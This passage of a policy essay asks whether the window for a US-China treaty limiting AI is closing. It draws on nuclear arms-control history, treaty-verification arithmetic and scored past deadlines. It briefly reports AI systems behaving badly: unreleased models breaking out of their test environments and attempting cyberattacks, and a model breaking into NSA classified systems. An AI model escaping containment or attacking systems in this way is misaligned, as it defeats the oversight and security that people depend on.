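The difference in the first row makes agreement easier. In 1946 Stalin would have had to restrain himself first and trust Truman to disarm later. The United States and China could stop the same kind of work on the same day, and neither would have to hand over a stockpile while the other kept one. But their positions are not equal. Miotti points out that one company in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced chips, using machines from a single Dutch firm and mostly designs from the American company NVIDIA. A treaty built on control of that supply chain would put Beijing in something like Stalin's position, with the other side's friends running the inspections and holding the materials.

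Private ownership, which this literature often lists as an obstacle that the negotiators of 1946 did not face, matters less once a government decides to act. According to Miotti, the Trump administration used export controls in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, and the company had to disable both. A government that can force a company to disable its products can probably also enforce a treaty limit it has agreed to. Companies can still lobby against a treaty, as mining companies lobbied Baruch, and they can carry on the science whatever governments do.

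Copying is a worse problem, because a trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file can run the model without repeating the training. Vermeer compares this with encryption software, which the American government tried to keep from foreigners by restricting exports. The controls probably slowed its spread, but the users who most wanted strong encryption got it anyway. American software firms lost business, and the weak versions made for export left security holes that still caused trouble decades later. Vermeer concludes that governments have always found it far harder to control information than physical things. Leaked nuclear secrets could not be taken back, but the countries that received them still had to find uranium.

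For AI, this favours a treaty that stops companies from training more capable models. Such a treaty could still work after many existing models have leaked, because training the next one requires a large data centre. A treaty that tries to confine existing models to a few trusted hands would stop working much sooner. Superintelligence treaties such as the draft by Scher and colleagues are of the first kind, since they aim to halt dangerous advances in AI while preserving access to the systems people already use.

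The table leaves out speed because it affects every row. The consultants of 1946 based their plan on the scarcity of rich uranium ore, and prospectors proved that assumption wrong within about ten years. Most current warnings are that an equivalent assumption about AI will fail sooner.

### Before the chips become untraceable

Miotti makes this claim most fully in the June 2026 article, where he warns that better algorithms and smaller chips could defeat monitoring. As evidence that monitoring works now, he cites the Federation of American Scientists, which mapped the construction of a data centre in the United Arab Emirates from free satellite pictures. He is less definite about the future, calling it only "possible" that monitoring will fail within a few years. In September he repeated the call in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, where he urges governments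 not to wait for another warning shot.

The estimate "within a few years" depends on guesses. Suppose that building a superintelligence would take 100,000 advanced chips today, and that inspectors can reliably find any site with more than 10,000. If better algorithms and chips divide the requirement by three each year, it will take 2.1 years to drop below what inspectors can find. If they halve it each year, that will take 3.3 years, and if they cut it by a third each year, 5.7 years. Nobody knows the starting number, because nobody has built a superintelligence. If it is a million chips, the 2.1 years becomes 4.2.

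Inspectors can improve too. If the requirement falls to a third of its previous level each year, but inspectors learn to find sites a third smaller each year, the window lasts 3.3 years instead of 2.1. Hatz reports that Mauricio Baker, who studied verification in nuclear treaties, thinks the difficulties of verifying AI agreements could shrink to a level nuclear negotiators coped with if governments concentrate on hardware and develop the methods in advance. Girish Sastry and colleagues, who favour controlling chips, admit that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that releasing a trained model has no nuclear equivalent.

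The nuclear record broadly supports Miotti's argument, since no diplomat could have reversed the uranium finds that made control of the mines unworkable. But it also suggests that the most urgent job is to know where the chips are, which is a different priority from his. Governments can start keeping records of that without a treaty, and doing so would keep the window for a treaty open longer. Without those records, signing a treaty soon would not help much, because inspectors would begin with large numbers of chips already unaccounted for.

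### Before AI takes over AI research

Garton Ash (2026), in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, reported from Silicon Valley in August that experts there expect an extraordinary takeoff within the next couple of years, with AI training each new generation of AI until systems are in many ways more intelligent than people. If they are right, a treaty after about mid-2028 may be too late.

Automation would threaten a treaty mainly by shortening the time other countries have to respond to cheating. The consultants of 1946 counted on about a year's warning. Suppose a country that breaks an AI treaty would also need 12 months to build something dangerous, and its rivals would need three months to notice and five more to respond. The rivals would have four months to spare. If automated researchers doubled the speed of the cheating country's work, it would need only six months, and the rivals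 would be two months late. In this example, the treaty would no longer give enough warning if automation made the work more than 1.5 times as fast.

The speed-up could be smaller than that if experiments on chips, rather than the number of researchers, limit progress, since a secret project would be short of chips. Automated researchers could also help inspectors. So automation would not necessarily rule out an agreement, but verification would have to meet a higher standard.

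Time is a harder problem for those who take the forecast seriously. The SALT talks lasted 30 months, from November 1969 to May 1972, and the second attempt at Open Skies took 34 months from Bush's proposal to the signing. Talks of either length that began in November 2026 would end in 2029. Negotiators in Moscow finished the partial test ban in less than two weeks in July 1963, but only after nearly five years of argument about the same terms. If the Silicon Valley forecast is correct, reaching an agreement in time would require either an existing text or a crisis that makes both governments hurry.

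The main reason to doubt this deadline is that the forecast comes from people in an industry excited about its own product. They may still know best, as the Chicago scientists did in 1945. But the nuclear precedent supports the forecast less than it seems to, because those scientists were judging how fast rivals could catch up, while the takeoff would be unprecedented.

### While one country is ahead

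Some arguments for acting soon depend on an American lead. Guerreschi tells Trump that a treaty would secure American economic leadership and prevent Chinese dominance, which makes sense only while the US is ahead. He gives no date for the end of that lead.

The nuclear record is strong evidence against this one, since the first limits on strategic weapons came only after the Soviet Union had caught up. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues explain the success of the Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly, saying it became possible once both superpowers were vulnerable and shared an interest in keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe also think equal power on both sides is among the conditions that might have made international control possible.

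The leader may also overestimate how long its lead will last. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, most American policymakers in the 1940s did not look more than a decade ahead, and many were sure they could keep their lead. General Groves thought so little of Soviet industry that he supported publishing an official account of how the bomb worked, and the Soviet secret police had 30,000 copies of a translation printed. Vermeer thinks a monopoly on advanced AI might prove as unrealistic as the American monopoly on the bomb. Hatz reviews a study of the wartime bomb project by Toby Ord, who concludes that key ideas would leak even from a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos, so rival teams would stay close behind.

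There is still a case for acting soon. Robert Trager and others have modelled AI as a race in which safety suffers when competitors are close, and Hatz reports a similar finding by Eoghan Stafford and colleagues. A leader with a year to spare has time to be careful. This is a reason for the leader to slow down on its own while it can, but it isn't evidence that its rival will sign an agreement more readily now than later.

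People who did not want an agreement have also used the argument from a temporary lead. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot wanted the United States to make Moscow choose between the Baruch Plan and atomic attacks on its nuclear plants. "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" is much milder, since it rests on deterrence, but it also contemplates attacks on a rival's AI projects. Strategists who say a lead will soon vanish should expect some listeners to conclude that they ought to use it while they can.

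### While the politics are favourable

Guerreschi dates this window to 2025 to 2027 and writes that "it is all in the hands of two men," Trump and Xi. His post, written before April 2026, lists four meetings planned between them that year, Xi's repeated calls for global governance of AI, and worried people around Trump. He also cites polls in which 63% of American voters thought it likely that humans would lose control of AI and 77% supported a strong treaty.

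Some of this has held up. The two leaders met in Washington in September 2026 and confirmed a third and fourth meeting before the end of the year (*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'*, 2026). They also agreed on the talks and the incident channel, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares to the nuclear hotline. Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). The governments had promised the next exchange for November, and on 11 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

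The White House's name for the talks, the Super Intelligence Dialogue, is misleading. Trump uses "super intelligence" to replace "artificial intelligence", a term he dislikes, and does not mean AI that surpasses people. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese government's text still calls the talks the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Neither statement mentions limits on what anyone may build.

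Governments have agreed to talk easily before. In December 1945 the Soviets accepted a UN commission on atomic energy, and Stalin kept building his bomb. The hotline agreement of June 1963 is a more encouraging precedent, since the partial test ban followed within seven weeks. But both came after the Cuban missile crisis, and negotiators had been working on the test ban for years. The 2026 dialogue is modest evidence that both governments see some risk worth discussing, but it gives little indication of which of them would stop.

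Some evidence also suggests that this is not a favourable moment in Washington. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said at the summit that the technology must develop under human control. In June Miotti, who also wants a treaty, saw minimal appetite in Washington for international cooperation. In his post, Guerreschi counts Trump's low approval ratings as part of the opening, but he does not discuss ratification, and a weak president has more trouble winning the two thirds of the Senate that a treaty needs. A deal made without the Senate would depend on whoever takes office in January 2029.

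Political conditions have also changed faster than Guerreschi's three-year window suggests. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. He wanted common safety standards among companies in democratic countries and as much coordination with authoritarian governments as possible. The historian Ferguson (2026), in *AIpocalypse Now*, wrote that nearly everyone seemed to agree within days, and took the sudden unanimity as a bad sign for rational decisions. At the United Nations that month, world leaders called for restraint in the race. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, replied for the Future of Life Institute that such calls were welcome but that the situation needed practical solutions. If opinion can move this far in a few weeks, it can move back as quickly, and it can also return after 2027. Guerreschi's claim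 that conditions will not be as good again in the foreseeable future is therefore the weakest part of his argument, even if his reading of 2026 was partly right.

A voluntary slowdown by AI companies would have a successful precedent in biology. In the 1970s scientists paused certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they understood the risks. Vermeer reports that academic and industrial laboratories observed the pause universally, and that a Soviet delegation joined the consensus at the 1975 conference in Asilomar, California, which set the terms for resuming. The scientists could agree partly because they meant the pause to be temporary and knew what would end it. Later calls for a moratorium on editing human embryos did not stop a Chinese scientist from announcing the first gene-edited babies in 2018. The AI companies now discussing the pace of development are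 competitors with investors to satisfy, so their position is closer to the embryo-editing case than to the 1970s pause.

### AI deadlines that have already passed

Few warnings about AI since 2023 gave a date by which anyone could check them. These four did.

| Warning | Deadline | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matt Clifford, adviser to the British prime minister, June 2023: AI models two years on could pose threats that kill many people | June 2025 | No such attack | Not borne out, though he described a capability and not a prediction of attacks |
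| Dario Amodei to a US Senate subcommittee, July 2023: in two to three years AI could help many more people carry out large biological attacks | July 2026 | No known attack, but companies tightened safeguards | Partly right about the capability |
| Anthropic, October 2024: governments should act within eighteen months because the window for prevention is closing | April 2026 | Some rules, and more government action soon afterwards | Wrong about the window, so far |
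| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, September 2025: governments should agree on international limits by the end of 2026 | 31 December 2026 | The United States and China agreed to talk | Almost certainly missed |

The two warnings from 2023 were about what AI would be able to do. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help people who have basic training make biological or chemical weapons. This gives some support to Amodei's timing, though the evidence comes from his own company. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld another model, Mythos, from wide release because of its skill at cyberattacks. According to Miotti, the head of the National Security Agency said that Mythos had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. These events suggest that the warnings were roughly right about how fast dangerous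 abilities would arrive. There has been no large attack, which may mean that the danger was smaller than it looked or that the safeguards worked.

The other two concerned what governments would still be able to do. Anthropic's eighteen months ended in late April 2026. By then California had passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish their safety plans, and the European Union had begun to apply rules to general-purpose models, but the American federal government had done little. By late June the Trump administration had set up voluntary reviews of new models before release and had used export controls against Anthropic itself. These events are consistent with a mild reading of the company's claim, that later regulation is more hurried and worse, but not with the strict reading, that the chance to act would be gone.

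The *Global Call* asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. As of early December, no government has signed the kind of agreement it asked for. The campaign's supporters warned of a closing window, so if they ask for a treaty in 2027, they will be conceding that the window did not close at the end of 2026. They may have chosen that date to hurry diplomats, not to estimate when the window would close. That is a reasonable tactic, but it would mean the date is not evidence about how long governments have.

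Most of the other appeals are not specific enough to be proved right or wrong in this way. In June 2024 Guerreschi wrote in *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence* that the world urgently needed a Baruch Plan for AI, but he gave no deadline. About a year and a half later he described a window that would last until 2027. The open letter of March 2023 asked laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. The laboratories refused, but the letter did not specify what would become impossible if they did.

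## What should be shown before claiming that a window is closing on AI?

Most appeals to hurry on AI name a danger, and a few name a date. A government deciding whether to act on one also needs two probabilities. Let p be the chance that rivals reach a lasting agreement if somebody pushes for it now, and q the chance if the push comes later. The window is closing when p is larger than q. Acting now pays when

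(p − q) × L > C

where L is the loss that the agreement would avoid and C is the cost of acting early. C covers whatever the government gives up by pushing now instead of later, including the damage if the alarm turns out to be false.

Suppose p is 17% and q is 5%. The difference is 12 percentage points, so a push is worth making if the loss is more than 8.3 times its cost (1 divided by 0.12). If the agreement would prevent $100 billion of damage, the push would be worth making if it cost less than $12 billion.

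### Which figure matters most

| Chance now (p) | Chance later (q) | The loss must be more than |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 5% | 8.3 times the cost |
| 34% | 5% | 3.4 times |
| 8.5% | 5% | 29 times |
| 17% | 2.5% | 6.9 times |
| 17% | 10% | 14 times |
| 17% | 15% | 50 times |
| 17% | 17% or more | No multiple is enough |

The formula depends only on the gap between p and q, so a high p doesn't help if q is nearly as high. Estimates like these can easily be wrong by a factor of two. An error that large in p could put the required multiple anywhere from 3.4 to 29, while the same error in q would put it between 6.9 and 14. Analysts should therefore spend most of their time estimating p. But people tend to leave q out altogether. Guerreschi's evidence about planned summits and opinion polls, for example, bears on p but not q.

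The formula treats an early push and a late one as alternatives, which is right only if a failed early push ruins the later chance. If a failure now would leave the later chance unchanged, the parties get two tries. The gain from pushing now is then p × (1 − q), or about 16 points, and the loss has to be only 6.2 times the cost for pushing now to be worthwhile. The gain is positive even when p and q are equal. If both are 5%, the gain is 4.75 points and the multiple is 21. So there can be a good reason to try for an agreement now even if no window is closing, provided that the cost of trying is low and failure does no harm. The partial test ban of 1963 shows that failure does not always do harm.

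The timing of the harm also matters. If half of the loss would occur before a later agreement took effect, that agreement could prevent only the other half, and the multiple in the first row of the table would drop from 8.3 to 6.9.

### Six standards

Historians test a supposed missed opportunity mainly against private records, which nobody has in advance. But a strategist can try to meet a present-day version of most of their tests.

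1. Name the parties and the terms. The claim should specify which governments would sign, what each would stop doing and who would check. "An AI treaty" is as vague as "accepting the Soviet proposal of 1955".
2. Show what the other side wants, using costly signals. Moscow's withdrawal from Austria in 1955 was a better one than its disarmament proposal.
3. Identify what closes the window, by when, and how an observer would see it happening. The first hydrogen bomb test had a date and a visible result.
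4. Use a reference class, meaning the set of similar past cases from which one estimates a likelihood, that includes failures, successes and chances that returned. Leaving out the successes makes p too low, and leaving out the chances that returned makes q too low.
5. State what would prove the claim wrong, in writing and before the date arrives.
6. Price a false alarm.

Nuclear history can illustrate the reference class, although its famous cases are not a fair sample. Eight of the proposals that failed were the Baruch Plan, Stalin's offer on Germany, the pledge not to test hydrogen bombs, the Soviet programme of May 1955, Open Skies, the complete test ban of 1963, the missile freeze of 1964 and the ban on multiple warheads. Four of these came back at least in part. The missile freeze and the test ban that formed part of the 1955 programme each took eight years to return, the complete test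 ban took 33 and Open Skies took 37.

The other four never came back on similar terms. Three of them (the Baruch Plan, the hydrogen bomb pledge and the ban on multiple warheads) would have stopped a weapon before one or both sides had it, and nobody could recover the bargain once both sides had built the weapon. Limits on AI systems that do not exist yet belong with these three. That is a reason to expect a low q, but also a low p, because all three failed at the first attempt. The closest success is the 1972 treaty on missile defence, which capped a technology before either side had deployed much of it.

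### What a false alarm costs

Negotiators in a hurry use whatever measure is available. Treaties on AI training would limit the computing power used in a training run because, as Scher and colleagues explain, nobody can predict a new system's capabilities before a company trains it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats the size of a run as an acceptable proxy for danger today but predicts that it will become inadequate. The 1972 freeze on missile launchers shows how a proxy can fail, because it did not limit warheads and both sides could add more to each missile.

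A hurried treaty may also have no plan for ending it. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that it is unclear which conditions should lead governments to relax the limits, and that the world forgoes the benefits of AI for as long as broad limits last. Those benefits are significant. Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but also recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

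Warning that limits are coming can also encourage racing, because it gives a government a reason to get ahead before they freeze its position. A government that slows down alone may make matters worse. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind, during the period when AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. In the worked example, the follower races. The leader adopts a monthly ceiling on risk and a delay before companies may use a new model for AI research. These rules make the leader's own programme safer but raise the risk for the world as a whole, because they slow the leader late in the period, when the follower can draw level with very capable systems of its own. The inputs are illustrative and include a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, so the direction of the effect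 is more useful than its size.

A false alarm also makes the people who raised it less credible. Suppose officials think a campaign is equally likely to be a good judge of deadlines, who is right 60% of the time, or a poor one, who is right 10% of the time. After one wrong deadline, they should think there is a 31% chance that the campaign is a good judge, and after two, a 16% chance. The supporters of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* will probably face this problem in January. A false alarm also lowers q, because officials are less likely to act on the next warning, so it can help close a window that was open.

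### Evidence before the event

These standards may seem impossible to meet in time. The private records of 1946 and 1955 took decades to come out. If AI strategists had to wait that long to learn what Beijing and Washington privately wanted in 2026, they would learn it too late to use it.

That is right about archives, but a strategist, unlike a historian, can still put questions to the other government. The Western delegates passed up that chance when they adjourned the disarmament talks in May 1955.

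An invented example shows how useful one question can be. Suppose there is a 30% chance that Beijing would accept a certain limit on AI. A push for a treaty succeeds half the time if Beijing would accept the limit and 3% of the time if it would not, so p, the overall chance of success, is 17%. Before pushing, Washington privately proposes that a joint team inspect one data centre in each country. A government willing to accept the limit agrees to the inspections 80% of the time, and an unwilling one 20%. If Beijing agrees, p rises to 33%, and if it refuses, p falls to 8%. With q held at 5% for simplicity, the loss must be at least 3.6 times the cost to justify the push after a yes, and 39 times the cost after a no.

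A sincere government must be able to grant the request. Coe and Vaynman found that states refuse inspectors because of what else the inspectors would learn, so a refusal to open a military site would reveal little about Beijing's view of AI limits. Asking to inspect a commercial data centre would be a better test.

The standards also don't require certainty. A strategist who estimates p at 6% and q at 2%, and gives reasons for both, meets them better than one who is sure that the window is closing but has never considered q.

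### When the harm cannot be undone

A stronger objection is that if AI could kill everyone, L is so much larger than C that even the smallest gap between p and q settles the matter. Barnett (2026) makes a careful argument like this in *The Closing Window*. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also produced the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. He argues that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or which AI system would be capable enough to set off a dangerous chain of improvements. Governments may learn where the threshold was only after crossing it, so he thinks they should act early.

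The arithmetic is correct. If the loss is 1,000 times the cost, a gap of just over a tenth of a percentage point is enough to justify pushing now, but only if p is larger than q. At those stakes, pushing now yields a net gain of nine times the cost if p is 2% and q is 1%, and a net loss of eleven times the cost if those values are swapped. High stakes make it more important to find out whether the window is closing, but they are not evidence that it is.

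Irreversible harm can also be part of the cost. Suppose a hurried push made a rival speed up, raising the chance of the same disaster by one percentage point. C would then be at least 1% of L, however terrible the disaster, so p would have to exceed q by more than one percentage point to justify the push. Bertrand Russell's 1948 argument for risking war immediately underrated this kind of cost.

The objection does succeed for steps that cost little. Barnett recommends several of these, and stresses that they do not amount to a halt:

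- find out where the existing AI chips are, and build tamper-resistant location reporting into new ones;
- steer small buyers towards renting computing power from large data centres instead of owning chips;
- pay for research on monitors that can distinguish training a model from running one;
- require companies to report capabilities and serious incidents;
- exchange information with China about the location of large data centres.

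Similarly, a RAND strategy paper, summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, advises the United States to spend money now on keeping its options open, including on technology to verify agreements it has not yet decided to make. Such steps work largely by raising q. People who support them deserve credit for trying to make their own closing-window claim false.

Barnett recommends export controls on chip-making equipment, so that a few easily watched factories go on producing nearly all the advanced chips. He also wants enough trust between Washington and Beijing for each to inspect the other. Export controls may help to track chips but damage that trust, and a strategist should consider both effects.

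### Limits on training before AI automates research

The claim that governments must agree to limit large training runs before AI automates AI research is a good one to score because its supporters have worked it out in more detail than most. Barnett's argument for it has four steps.

1. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few. Inspectors can therefore control training far more easily than use.
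2. Once a model can do AI research, its owner can make rapid progress just by running it.
3. Better algorithms reduce the computing power that a given level of ability requires. Estimates of the reduction range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. In the earlier example of a model that needs 100,000 chips, the requirement drops below what inspectors can find in 2.1 years at the slow rate, but in under seven months at the fast one.
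4. Nobody can prove that a company has deleted a model. The largest openly available ones take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk, and training itself leaves copies on many machines.

The argument is strongest on who would sign and what they would agree to. The United States and China would sign and bring in their allies. They would ban training runs above a set size, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that would undermine the limit. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues would ban using more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further, and they note that models trained with about 10²² have so far seemed harmless. They and Barnett leave open Finke's question of when the limits should end.

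Supporters have almost no costly signals of what each government wants. In the weeks before the September summit, after the heads of several American AI companies had called for a slowdown, China's foreign ministry dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering". On the same day, Trump wrote that the only guardrail the United States needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). The summit produced no limits, only the AI talks and the incident channel, which are listed seventh in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

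The November meeting in Shenzhen added a little. Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the American Treasury Secretary in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails". jacquesthibs (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence* that China's own record of the meeting is short and gives little more detail. The same post discusses an essay published a few days earlier in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, which warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival but did not call for slowing down. The Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement a very plain idea. Both firms may be boasting, but spending on self-improving models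 is stronger evidence than an essay because it is harder to fake.

Chinese statements about an AI slowdown are mixed evidence on whether China is in a Prisoners' Dilemma or Deadlock. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article for the state-run Global Times, Chinese experts describe calls for a slowdown as a way to contain China and keep America ahead. A government in a Prisoners' Dilemma would say this if it did not trust the other side. But on 2 December Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" and that China should not accept restrictions because of "one concern or another", which sounds more like Deadlock. His remark is weak evidence because an adviser does not make policy, and because *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports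 it second-hand from the South China Morning Post.

Salib (2026) and Simon Goldstein argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten China's trade to get a mutual deal. If they are right, China would refuse a freeze at today's levels.

Washington has not sent a costly signal either. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and resume only if Beijing seems determined to race regardless. Such a pause would be a costly signal because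 it would use up part of America's lead. Anthropic's recent decision to delay training its next model by six weeks is not a costly signal, since Lifland's group estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

Gan's model suggests that the leader could send a longer signal without losing its lead. A follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped completely, because about four fifths of the follower's initial progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. A three-month pause would leave the leader ahead by a smaller margin. If the follower depends less on copying than Gan assumes, the leader would lose more of its lead during the pause.

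Barnett describes a clear mechanism that would close the window but gives no date. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Georgetown University's research centre CSET on a July 2025 expert workshop, describes disagreement about how far AI research could be automated and identifies evidence that could help settle it. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that AI cannot yet build its successors without human help but may soon be able to. Governments could also move the date. Lifland estimates that making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for research would delay full automation of AI research by about two months.

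Gan does give a date, but it is for when a pause in AI training would stop being worthwhile. Suppose two countries pause training while their stocks of chips keep growing. If one secretly resumes, it has more chips than when the pause began, so it reaches the old frontier sooner and the other has less time to respond. In Gan's example, the follower's catch-up time shrinks from 12 months to 5.7 after two years. Catching a cheat in time therefore takes more and more monitoring, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than a country gains from the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes a pause unworkable from the first day.

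So two governments could sign in time and still not have a lasting agreement. The AI Futures Project, Lifland's group, has proposed a five-year pause, more than three times as long as Gan's example allows. A treaty that also limited the number of new chips would extend that time, but it would be harder to negotiate.

Barnett's historical precedent is the START treaties, under which two hostile powers accepted intrusive monitoring. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks such monitoring is impossible. But it is a single successful case, and it comes from a time when both sides had already built the weapons and knew them well. The three attempts to stop a weapon before both sides had it are closer to the AI case, and Barnett would need to explain why limits on training would do better than those attempts did.

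The claim is weakest on what would prove it wrong. If governments can learn where the threshold was only after crossing it, no earlier observation can count against the claim. Barnett may well be right about how little anyone knows, but supporters could still say in advance what would show they were wrong. For example, they could agree that they were wrong if independent evaluators find AI doing most of the research at a leading company and, two years later, inspectors can still locate every site capable of training a stronger model.

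Barnett addresses only part of the harm a false alarm could do. He argues that the preparatory steps cost relatively little and that letting people use existing models would reduce the cost of the limits. He does not estimate the benefits lost if unnecessary limits last for years, or what happens if China races while America holds back.

| Standard | Score | What would improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Parties and terms | Passes | A rule for ending the limits |
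| The other side's preferences | Fails | An inspected data centre or a declared stock of chips |
| What closes the window, and when | Half | An agreed measure of research automation, published regularly |
| Reference class | Fails | Cases of limits on weapons that did not exist yet |
| What would prove it wrong | Fails | A written forecast and an outside judge |
| Price of a false alarm | Half | An estimate for the limits as well as the preparations |

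A claim with a low score may still be true, but its p and q are guesses. Suppose there is a 70% chance that workable terms exist, a 20% chance that Beijing would then accept them, a 30% chance that Washington would too, and a 50% chance that the agreement would last. Then p is the product, 2.1%. If automation later cuts the chance of workable terms to 30% and the chance of lasting to 40%, and both governments stay as reluctant as before, q is 0.7%. On these numbers the window is closing, and a push now is worthwhile if the loss is more than about 72 times the cost. People who think AI could kill everyone will say the loss easily exceeds that.

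But automation could also frighten both governments. If it doubled each one's willingness to sign, q would be 2.9%, and the window would be opening even though verification got harder. So the claim depends on whether fear makes governments more willing to sign faster than automation weakens verification, which Barnett's technical argument cannot settle. The evidence from 2026 slightly favours him. After unreleased models broke out of their test environments and attempted cyberattacks, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for a slowdown within weeks, while both governments rejected one but agreed to talk. If the next incident moves the governments as far as this one moved the companies, q should be re-estimated.
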